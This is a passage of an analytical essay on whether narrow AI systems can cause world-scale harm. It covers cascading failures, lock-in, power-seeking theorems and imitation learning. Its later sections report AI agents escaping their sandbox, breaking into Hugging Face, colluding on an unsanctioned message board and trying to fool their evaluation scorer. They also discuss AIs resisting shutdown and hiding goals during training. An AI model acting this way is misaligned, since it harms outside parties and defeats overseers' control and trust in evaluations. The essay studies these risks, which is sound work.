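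A broad target also makes steering easier. A bacterium can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet Principia Cybernetica Web points out that this is normally enough for it to find food and escape poisons, because many places are suitable. A recommender that scores better when its users become more predictable, whichever direction they change in, also has a broad target.

### What lets one push go a long way

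Most pushes have little or no effect because most things people rely on have some buffering. A push can do much more harm if the system is already near instability, many identical copies push at once, the harm happens faster than people can detect it, or nothing is in place to slow or stop it. Irreversibility makes the harm last.

The blackout of August 14, 2003 began when high-voltage lines in Ohio sagged into trees and shut down. The alarm software at the local utility had failed, so its operators didn't realise how serious the problem was. As other lines overloaded, protective relays, which can only disconnect a line, cut them off, and each disconnection pushed more current onto the lines that remained. The final collapse took minutes, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. When a network has enough spare capacity, losing a line is routine, and the same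 relay actions would have protected it.

An optimizer can itself bring a system closer to instability. Spare capacity, cash reserves and empty hospital beds cost money every day but are useful only occasionally, so a proxy such as this year's costs misses most of their value. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, optimization pushes an omitted attribute to its minimum whenever that frees resources for the proxy. If the omitted attribute is the safety margin, the proxy improves while K, the buffering in Ashby's formula, shrinks. Grid operators guard against this by requiring the network to survive the loss of any single major component, but few other industries have such a clear rule.

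Identical copies of a program can all fail at the same time, even if each copy fails no more often than a different program would. Suppose each of 1,000 hospitals has scheduling software that fails on 1% of days. If the programs are all different and fail independently, about ten hospitals have trouble on a typical day, and the other 990 can take their urgent patients. If the hospitals all use the same program and it fails everywhere at once, all 1,000 have trouble on about one day in a hundred, and there is nowhere to send urgent patients. In both cases, ten hospitals a day have trouble on average.

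On July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent out a small faulty file that crashed about 8.5 million computers in the 78 minutes before it was withdrawn. That was Microsoft's estimate, and it amounted to less than 1% of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows and regularly receives files that describe new threats. This file used 21 inputs, but Falcon supplied only 20, so the program tried to read memory it shouldn't have and Windows crashed. The company's tests had missed the mismatch because earlier files accepted any value for the last input. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had $5.4 billion in direct losses.

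Because the file did no searching and pursued no proxy, the case isolates the effects of copies, speed and a missing brake from those of an optimizer. CrowdStrike had sent the file to all its customers at once instead of trying it on a few first. The case also shows how much harder damage is to repair than to cause. One file broke the machines, but fixing them often meant that a worker had to go to each computer, restart it in a special mode and delete the file. CrowdStrike reported within about ten days that roughly 99% of its Windows installations were running again. People still had the design of a working computer, so they knew exactly what state to return to.

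The speed of harm matters relative to how fast people find out about it. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* gives the example of a thermostat on a water bath, which can't respond to somebody approaching with a cold flask until the water has begun to cool. People mostly regulate technology the same way, by reacting to harm that has started, which works if the harm is still small when they react. But the market crash of 2010 was over before officials could have met to discuss it.

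Harm can also be too slow to prompt a response. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, argues that people would probably have acted together sooner on climate change if its effects had appeared more quickly. He expects faster change to make people more likely to recognize a problem but less likely to fix it in time. On balance, he thinks faster change is perhaps worse, because institutions act slowly even when people are alarmed.

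A brake, such as a trading halt, is a many-to-one action, so using one takes little information. People who want to stop a system therefore have the same advantage as someone who wants to wreck one, as long as stopping it is safe. Turning off a feed for a day would annoy its users, but turning off a power grid to stop its controller would cause the blackout that people wanted to avoid.

Removing a cause doesn't always remove its effect. Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992 after the stock collapsed, and three decades later the stock was still far below its former size. The nearest parallel among the systems in this debate is X's ranker, which changed which accounts users followed, and the change remained after researchers turned the ranker off. Some losses, such as deaths, are permanent at once. Others become permanent later, because the people who knew how to do without the system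 have retired or those who profit from it resist change.

### Four systems under the same conditions

The hypothetical power-grid controller below sets generators' output and switches lines to keep costs low. The lockdown policy has three actions, like the kind Pan and colleagues simulated, but is used in real countries.

| Condition | Feed ranker | Execution algorithm | Lockdown policy | Power-grid controller |
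| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Already near instability | In a few countries at a time | On nervous days | Yes, while an epidemic is growing | When lines are heavily loaded |
| Many identical copies | One ranker serves billions | Many programs, few designs | Few, unless governments buy the same one | Few, unless utilities buy the same one |
| Outruns detection | Too slow to notice | Seconds or minutes | Infections show in weeks, other costs in years | Seconds |
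| No effective brake | The owner has one, outsiders rarely do | Good brakes on exchanges, weak ones elsewhere | Courts, elections and disobedience | Stopping it may cause a blackout |
| Hard to undo | Beliefs and habits remain | Mostly easy, unless debt spreads the loss | Deaths and lost schooling are permanent | Power returns in days, but large transformers can take years to replace |

None of the four fully meets every condition. An execution algorithm is fast and may trade in a fragile market, but exchanges can slow or halt trading, and most of the losses reverse. The feed ranker, by contrast, can do very little on any one day, but it works everywhere, its harm is hard to see, and switching it off doesn't restore what was there before.

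The lockdown policy has the fewest options and possibly the largest effect per action. Clarke imagines a health algorithm that minimises short-term excess deaths and recommends a complete lockdown, which eventually causes more deaths by harming mental health and prosperity. The algorithm would look successful as long as people judged it by short-term excess deaths. But people would notice a lockdown and argue about it from the first day.

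The worrying case for the grid is that utilities on several continents run the same learned controller and it makes the same mistake everywhere on the same day. Nobody has documented such a case. No power lines cross the Atlantic or the Pacific, so an electrical failure in North America can't spread to Europe or Asia. Shared software would remove some of that protection. A single CrowdStrike update disrupted otherwise unconnected airlines and hospitals in the same way. For the harm to last, the failure would also have to destroy equipment.

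### Harm that builds up slowly

The conditions so far cover the effects of a single push, but several writers think the greater danger is many small harms that people never fully reverse.

Clarke proposed five mechanisms of lock-in to explain why people in Christiano's story couldn't simply stop once things went wrong. One is short-term incentives. A police chief may know that a predictive policing program is biased but keep it because hiring people to do the work better would cost more and could raise the reported crime rate, which might end the chief's career. Another is regulatory capture, in which people who profit from a system lobby against limits on it. Clarke cites the $17 million that Facebook spent lobbying the American government in 2019.

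People also respond late when it is unclear whether anything is wrong. They may in fact be better off for a while, and those who say so can cite figures, while those who feel that something has gone wrong often cannot. Clarke thinks these three mechanisms would delay a repair but not prevent it forever.

He relies on the other two mechanisms, dependency and opposition, to make the effect permanent. Under dependency, giving up the systems becomes so disruptive that nobody will do it, just as nobody would give up electricity even if a study found that it made the distant future worse. If most doctors and lawyers were AI systems, the schools that trained human ones would close, and people would lose the skills they needed to go back. Under opposition, the systems resist correction by manipulating what people see and want or by preventing people from changing them.

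Clarke expects much less opposition from narrow systems. His example is an AI police service with limited resources that has to minimise the number of complaints before the end of the day. It might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it wouldn't start a long advertising campaign to persuade the public that complaining is pointless. Favouring people who don't complain would still corrupt the complaint figures every day, even if the system never planned more than a day ahead.

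He supports the mechanisms with historical examples. Farming communities grew faster than hunter-gatherers and displaced them, even though farming arguably made people's lives worse, and after some generations there were too many farmers to go back. In New Zealand, Māori tribes bought guns from the British, partly with land, because tribes without guns were losing wars to tribes that had them. Trade at first made Māori richer, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. In 1848 the British bought more than 30% of the country for around 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once they were strong enough, they broke agreements, confiscated land and fought.

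Clarke calls this evidence far from decisive and suggests looking for cases in which the same mechanisms failed to lock anything in. Ozone depletion is one such case, since governments acted even though companies had money at stake, any one country could gain by holding out, and the science was uncertain at first. The New Zealand case is also a poor analogy for narrow AI, because the British were people with their own plans.

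*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one. In the accumulative kind, many AI harms that people could survive separately, including manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and loss of trust, reduce institutions' capacity to absorb shocks, which Ashby calls buffering, until they collapse under a shock they would once have withstood.

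Kasirzadeh's argument depends on whether societies recover between harms. Suppose a country's institutions start with 100 units of resilience, and AI systems remove three units a year. If people restore two, the resilience is gone in a century. If they restore three, it never falls. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any country, but the example shows that establishing accumulation takes evidence that damage outpaces repair, not just a long list of harms. The persistent effects of X's ranker are one small piece of evidence for her argument, and platforms that changed their proxies after complaints are some evidence against it.

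*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and co-authors, explains why repairs might get harder. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to make and share it. If AI takes over these roles, that dependence ends and much of the pressure to treat people well goes away. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens who pay little tax, as is already the case in some states with large oil revenues.

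Problems in one area would also worsen problems in the others. Companies that no longer need workers could spend their profits on changing the law, and AI-written media could persuade voters to accept it. Kulveit and his co-authors expect that people could lose their influence permanently in this way, even if AI improves only gradually and no system ever tries to take over.

### Does lock-in need systems that seek power?

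In a published reply to Clarke, one reader argues that none of his five mechanisms would plausibly lead to an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI unless the AI seeks power. The reader accepts that short-term incentives and ambiguity are real obstacles, but sees no reason to expect them to be much worse in several hundred years than they are today, so they can't explain a permanent loss. Regulatory capture is a problem of companies with bad aims, and making AI do what its owners want wouldn't solve it. Dependency could leave people unable to give up AI, but they could still fix its faults, as YouTube improved its recommendations. The reader counts the last mechanism, opposition from the AI systems, as a form of power-seeking.

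Another participant agreed that power-seeking is the main way such a problem would become permanent. Without power-seeking, they saw the pursuit of measurable goals as a missed opportunity, in the same category as a poor education system.

I think the reply mostly succeeds against the claim that a narrow optimizer could cause an existential catastrophe through these mechanisms alone, because an ad ranker can't oppose its own replacement. Clarke himself thought people's prospects were better if AI took the form of bounded services. In a comment on his essay, the AI researcher Rohin Shah wrote that dependency and opposition accounted for most of his expectation of lock-in. Without opposition, lock-in would have to come almost entirely from dependency.

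But dependency is more dangerous than the reply suggests. Its author assumes that people "remain capable of identifying and fixing problems with the AI", and deskilling is the loss of that capability. YouTube's engineers could change what the recommender counted because they understood it and could compare it with alternatives. A hospital system that had trained no human diagnosticians for thirty years would find it much harder to tell whether its software was wrong. This could happen without any planning by the software. People don't depend so heavily on today's rankers, so this part of the argument concerns specialized systems that do essential work, such as running a power grid or diagnosing disease.

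The reply also treats each mechanism separately, but a temporary delay can cause lasting harm if something else makes the damage permanent. Clarke notes that climate change followed this pattern. Incentives, lobbying and doubt delayed a response for decades, and the physics of the atmosphere made the results last. The mechanisms that cause delay don't have to worsen for centuries if irreversible harm happens in the first thirty years.

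Others think selection can have the same effect as intention. If companies use many AI systems and keep the most profitable, systems that happen to mislead their owners or customers may survive because misleading people makes money, even if no person or system planned the deception. Lock-in would then depend less on power-seeking, but this requires that buyers can't tell they are being misled and that competition is strong enough to put more careful companies at a disadvantage.

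Finally, the reply is about existential catastrophe, which is a higher bar than world-scale catastrophe. A failure that damaged health or government in dozens of countries for forty years would be world-scale even if people eventually recovered, and none of the reply's arguments rules out such a failure.

### One system or many?

All of these slow accounts assume something much larger than one narrow system. Clarke's essay supposes that AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy. In the AXRP interview, Christiano imagined about ten billion people living alongside 100 billion AI systems of human ability. His default picture of failure is a very rich person who gives orders to subordinates, but nothing ever happens and he can't learn why. Kasirzadeh combines different kinds of harm from different systems. The systems that Kulveit and his co-authors describe can replace most human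 work, so they are general as a group even if each one is a specialist.

These accounts therefore support the limited claim that narrow systems can contribute to a failure that none of them would cause alone, but they are not evidence that an ad ranker could ruin the world. Thousands of copies of one program can fail together without a long buildup, as CrowdStrike's did. Different programs can also each weaken something the others rely on, as when a feed lowers trust in newspapers, a pricing system reduces household savings, and a hospital scheduler removes the empty beds. That kind of failure takes years, and each owner can honestly report that their own system did little harm.

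The usual test of a cause asks whether the harm would have happened without the system. This test can fail when several systems contribute to the same harm. Suppose five systems each weaken a country's institutions, and any four would have been enough to cause a collapse. Removing any one system would not have prevented the collapse, so by this test none of the five caused it, even though removing all five would have prevented it. The test gives the right answer only when people apply it to the five systems together, and no regulator of advertising, finance, health or electricity monitors all five.

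## Can a system with a narrow task act outside it?

In the cases so far, systems caused harm by performing their assigned tasks, such as ranking posts or selling assets. In the best-known stories about AI with a narrow task, the system instead does things nobody asked for, because they help with the task.

### A chess robot, a spam filter and a portfolio

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that unless people designed it very carefully, even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous, because it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) explained that a robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot that aims to play good chess should try to stay on. Copying itself and acquiring resources serve the same aim, since a robot with more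 computers can search further ahead and play better.

Steve Omohundro picked chess as his example because it sounds harmless. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), the text of a 2008 talk, he recalled that a speaker on military robots had suggested the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro replied that chess machines could do harm too.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, gave the example of a superintelligent spam filter that could end spam most surely by getting rid of the people who send it. *Smarter than us* (Armstrong, 2014) argues more generally that humans dominate the planet through intelligence, not strength, and would lose control of the future to more intelligent machines. Elon Musk told a similar spam-filter story in October 2014, reported in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (Geier, 2014).

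In July 2017 Musk told a meeting of American state governors about a hypothetical AI whose only goal was to raise the value of a share portfolio. He said it could bet on arms manufacturers and against consumer companies, then start a war, perhaps by breaking into an airline's computers and sending a passenger plane over a war zone.

The systems in these stories have narrow tasks but broad capabilities and interfaces. The portfolio AI has roughly the job of a trading program, but to start a war it has to know that wars raise arms companies' share prices, know how governments react when someone shoots down an airliner, and reach computers outside any exchange.

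In his chess example, Omohundro also changes the goal without mentioning it. An ordinary chess program picks the best move in the current position, whereas his robot tries to play good chess for as long as it can. Only a goal like that gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a sceptical post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, takes Omohundro to be describing "AIs of the kind we already have". On that reading, his argument is wrong about chess programs, but it is more plausible as a warning about a general system whose owners give it the job of playing chess.

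### What a system needs to leave its task

To act outside its task, a system needs a model of the wider world that includes the effects of its own actions. It also needs to plan by comparing those effects before it acts, and it needs an output channel through which it can carry out the plan. The three stories assume that the system has all of these.

A Go program can plan better than any human, but only about moves on the board. The model it searches consists of positions on 361 points and the rules for moving from one position to the next. For each promising move, it examines likely replies and estimates its chance of winning. No position in this model represents a person reaching for the plug or a second computer it could use, so the search can't find a reason to resist the person or seize the computer. A stronger version would only look further ahead in the same model. The program's output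 is a point on the board, and it has no other way to affect anything.

A ranker that scores a fixed list has even less to work with. It doesn't compare possible futures, and it has learned mostly which people respond to which things. It can affect a country's politics because people see its output, but that output is only an order for existing items, so the ranker can't use it to threaten an engineer or pay a lobbyist. The simulated recommender that provoked its users into clicking more did plan ahead, taking into account how its users' opinions would change. But every action it took was a recommendation, so it never acted outside its task.

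### What the power-seeking theorems assume

Several researchers have tried to prove that agents with most goals would behave like the chess robot. The philosopher David Thorstad examined two of these attempts in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and concluded that neither supports the fear that AI will disempower humanity.

One of them, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, describes an agent that moves between states, each with its own reward. In an example, the agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down. Each room contains several states that the agent can move between, but shutdown is a single state that it can never leave. Turner and colleagues define the agent's power in a state s as

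power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

R(s) is the reward in s, V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, and γ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The average covers the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely each is. Power therefore means being well placed to achieve many different goals.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that a state with more options has more power under most reward functions. Here "most" means that if the rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shufflings favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. Shutdown offers only one option, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

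A simplified version shows why the number of states matters. Suppose a patient agent will settle permanently in one of ten states, one of which is shutdown. If rewards are assigned at random, shutdown has the highest reward one time in ten, so the agent avoids it 90% of the time. Thorstad then replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things like counting sheep. By the same reasoning, if Dreamland has 1,000 states and there are nine others, the best state is in Dreamland about 99% of the time, so the agent usually goes there.

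Thorstad thinks this leaves the theorem's defenders with two bad choices. They can say that an intelligent agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike. But then the number of states no longer decides what the agent does, so they can't use it to show that agents avoid shutdown. Or they can accept that agents would retire to Dreamland, which would give people an easy way to make agents safe.

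Turner and colleagues' result depends heavily on which states and options the modeller includes. They wrote that their agents would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible". A Go program's model doesn't include deactivation, and a ranker has no action that could prevent its own deactivation.

An earlier theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in 2015, gives its agent far more options. It divides the universe into regions, and the agent can act in every region at every step. In one example the regions contain bits, and the agent gains energy by scrambling bits in one region and uses it to improve another. The agent strips resources from any region it doesn't care about. Thorstad replies that designers could give a high weight to the region where people live, and resources would then flow towards people.

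This answer is weak for a narrow optimizer because its proxy gives no weight to most of what people value. That is why Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender drained diversity and well-being. An ad ranker is safer because it lacks the ability to act in every region, which the theorem assumes its agent has.

Thorstad also doubts that an agent will seize power just because power would be useful. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he cares about other people and the rule of law. He says existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, though he doesn't assume that a system that understands a moral rule will follow it. If this is reassuring at all, it is only about general models, which learn about morality from human text. A Go program learns nothing about morality, and is safe only because its model and output are so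 limited.

### Systems that only predict

A system can know a great deal about the world and still have very few ways to act on it. The clearest example is an imitation learner, which learns to predict what a person would do or write. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even an advanced one would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would allow human extinction if they did. A system that took control and then allowed extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a person, and training pushes the system to imitate people well.

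The usual objection is that a very good imitator might contain a planner. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2008 that predicting well requires deciding what to pay attention to. In his argument, some part of the system makes those decisions in order to predict accurately, and it could predict more accurately if it first took control of the world's resources.

Cohen and Hutter reply that this inner planner has no reason to think it affects anything outside the computer. During training, its choices affect only the calculation that produces the prediction, and nothing that happens after the prediction matters to its goal. The planner has to understand people in order to predict them, but a model in which its choices change only that calculation fits everything it has observed. A model in which they also change the planet would need an extra part that no observation supports.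 To act outside its task, a system therefore has to know what its own outputs do in the world, as well as how the world works.

In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that if a system can simulate a person making plans, the ability to plan exists somewhere inside it. Cohen and Hutter answer that working out a plan is different from carrying it out. To predict an engineer's next step, an imitator might work out which emails and payments would get some computers built, without sending the emails or making the payments. They give a similar answer to a scenario by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which an imitator decides that it is a character in a story about a superintelligence. A human author, they say, can describe a character who takes over a fictional world without knowing how to take over the real one, and the imitator copies the author.

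The most worrying scenario comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and co-authors, though it was not about imitators in particular. An inner planner might imitate people well during training to avoid correction, then pursue its own goal afterwards. Cohen and Hutter think training would tend to replace such a planner with something simpler or more useful. The planner's only useful job would be to approve the imitation that another part of the system had produced, which they say a rock could do. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how engineers build the network.

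One critic who agrees with the conclusion thinks the opening argument confuses ability with desire. The critic argues that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so we have no evidence about what people would do with that power. On this view, imitators are safe because they are weak, and any AI is safe if it is weak enough. A defender replied that few people want unlimited power and that humans gain power gradually. The critic is right that the history of human rulers proves little. The reply about the inner planner is stronger because it doesn't rely on that history.

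Cohen and Hutter's reply assumes that the system's choices have had no visible effect outside the calculation. A ranker is also a predictor, but it learns from people's responses to what it showed them, so its effects are visible in its training data. Krueger and colleagues found that ordinary training almost never taught their small system to exploit such effects, but an outer loop that selected among systems did. The case for safety is therefore stronger for a predictor that learns from a fixed record than for one that learns from the results of its own choices.

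### General models in narrow jobs

Large language models first learn to predict human text, but developers then train many of them by reinforcement learning on scored tasks. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement-learning agents that plan over long periods, and think that sufficiently capable agents of the second kind could plausibly make extinction likely. Their reassurance about imitators therefore doesn't extend to the agents that AI companies now assign to single tasks.

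Training a general model for one task can also change how it behaves in others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and co-authors trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. When they then asked it a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the training examples included a good reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security. This suggests that the model had learned something about the intent behind the examples, not just a habit of writing bad code.

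GPT-4o's ability to write about enslaving people came from its earlier, general training, and the insecure code changed which parts of that training it drew on. A ranker that has learned only from clicks has nothing comparable to draw on. The harm in this experiment was also limited to text, because the researchers only asked the model questions. Researchers at OpenAI later reversed the change with a few hundred benign examples.

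### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents with a narrow assignment acted far outside it. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity problems that require an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of these problems, some of which may have no solution. The company meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

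The agents reached the internet anyway. They also got into parts of OpenAI's research systems, an application run by a customer of another cloud company, and the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. At Hugging Face they obtained some private data and credentials for the staff messaging system. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data or its products. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI didn't learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack.

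Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, investigated the agents' conduct over six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* quotes their conclusion that the attack on Hugging Face "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer". The investigators told Forlini that the agents could already produce the answer to any problem without solving it. The agents attacked mainly to learn how to convince the automatic scorer that they had found the answers legitimately.

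The agents had read that ExploitGym checks how an agent finds an answer, but the scorer OpenAI was using checked only the answer itself, so their effort was wasted. In its explanation, OpenAI gives more weight to agents looking for solutions online. It also blames their persistence when problems seemed impossible. The agents rarely gave up, and 93% of the problems they discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no model had solved. In coding experiments by Zhong and colleagues, some models cheated much less when they could stop and ask for a human.

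Accounts of the agents' motives are less certain than the list of what they reached. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves in the time available, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators saw no sign of the model lying in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught it if it had.

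Like the robot in Omohundro's chess story, the agents broke into other people's machines for a limited task. But while the robot protects its ability to play, some of these agents gave up on their own problems to help the group. Mother Jones describes one that hesitated, then ran an experiment that would make it fail at its own problem.

Thorstad hopes that advanced systems will understand why some actions are wrong. In these records, the agents understood enough to recognise the problem, but the attack continued. One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then weighed this against its goal.

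### Did the tools make the difference?

Someone who thinks narrow systems are safe can reply that these agents were hardly narrow. They were general models that could write and run code. They could also install software through an internal OpenAI service that had its own internet connection, which in effect gave them a route to the network. At most, the case is evidence that a system's breadth affects how safe it is.

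This reply works as a defence of ad rankers and execution algorithms. The agents met every requirement for leaving a task, whereas a ranker in the same test would have produced a list of scores. The incident also did far less than world-scale damage, and the agents got in one another's way. Cotra still wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was judging how fast agents are improving, so her warning is also about general systems.

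But OpenAI had intended the agents to have a narrow interface, and the interface was less narrow than it thought. This kind of mistake matters little when a system can't look for gaps. If an engineer left an open internet connection next to an ad ranker, the ranker would go on sorting ads. A capable general agent may find the connection and use it. Access restrictions therefore have to be much more reliable for a general model than for a ranker, even if both have the same task. OpenAI's failure was not the only one of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

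Companies are also starting to build narrow products from general models. One example is the search-advertising system in *One-Step Retrieval Framework*, which gives its language model only a restricted interface. If the system's owner later let the model browse the web or run code to find better matches, the model's task would still be to choose ads.
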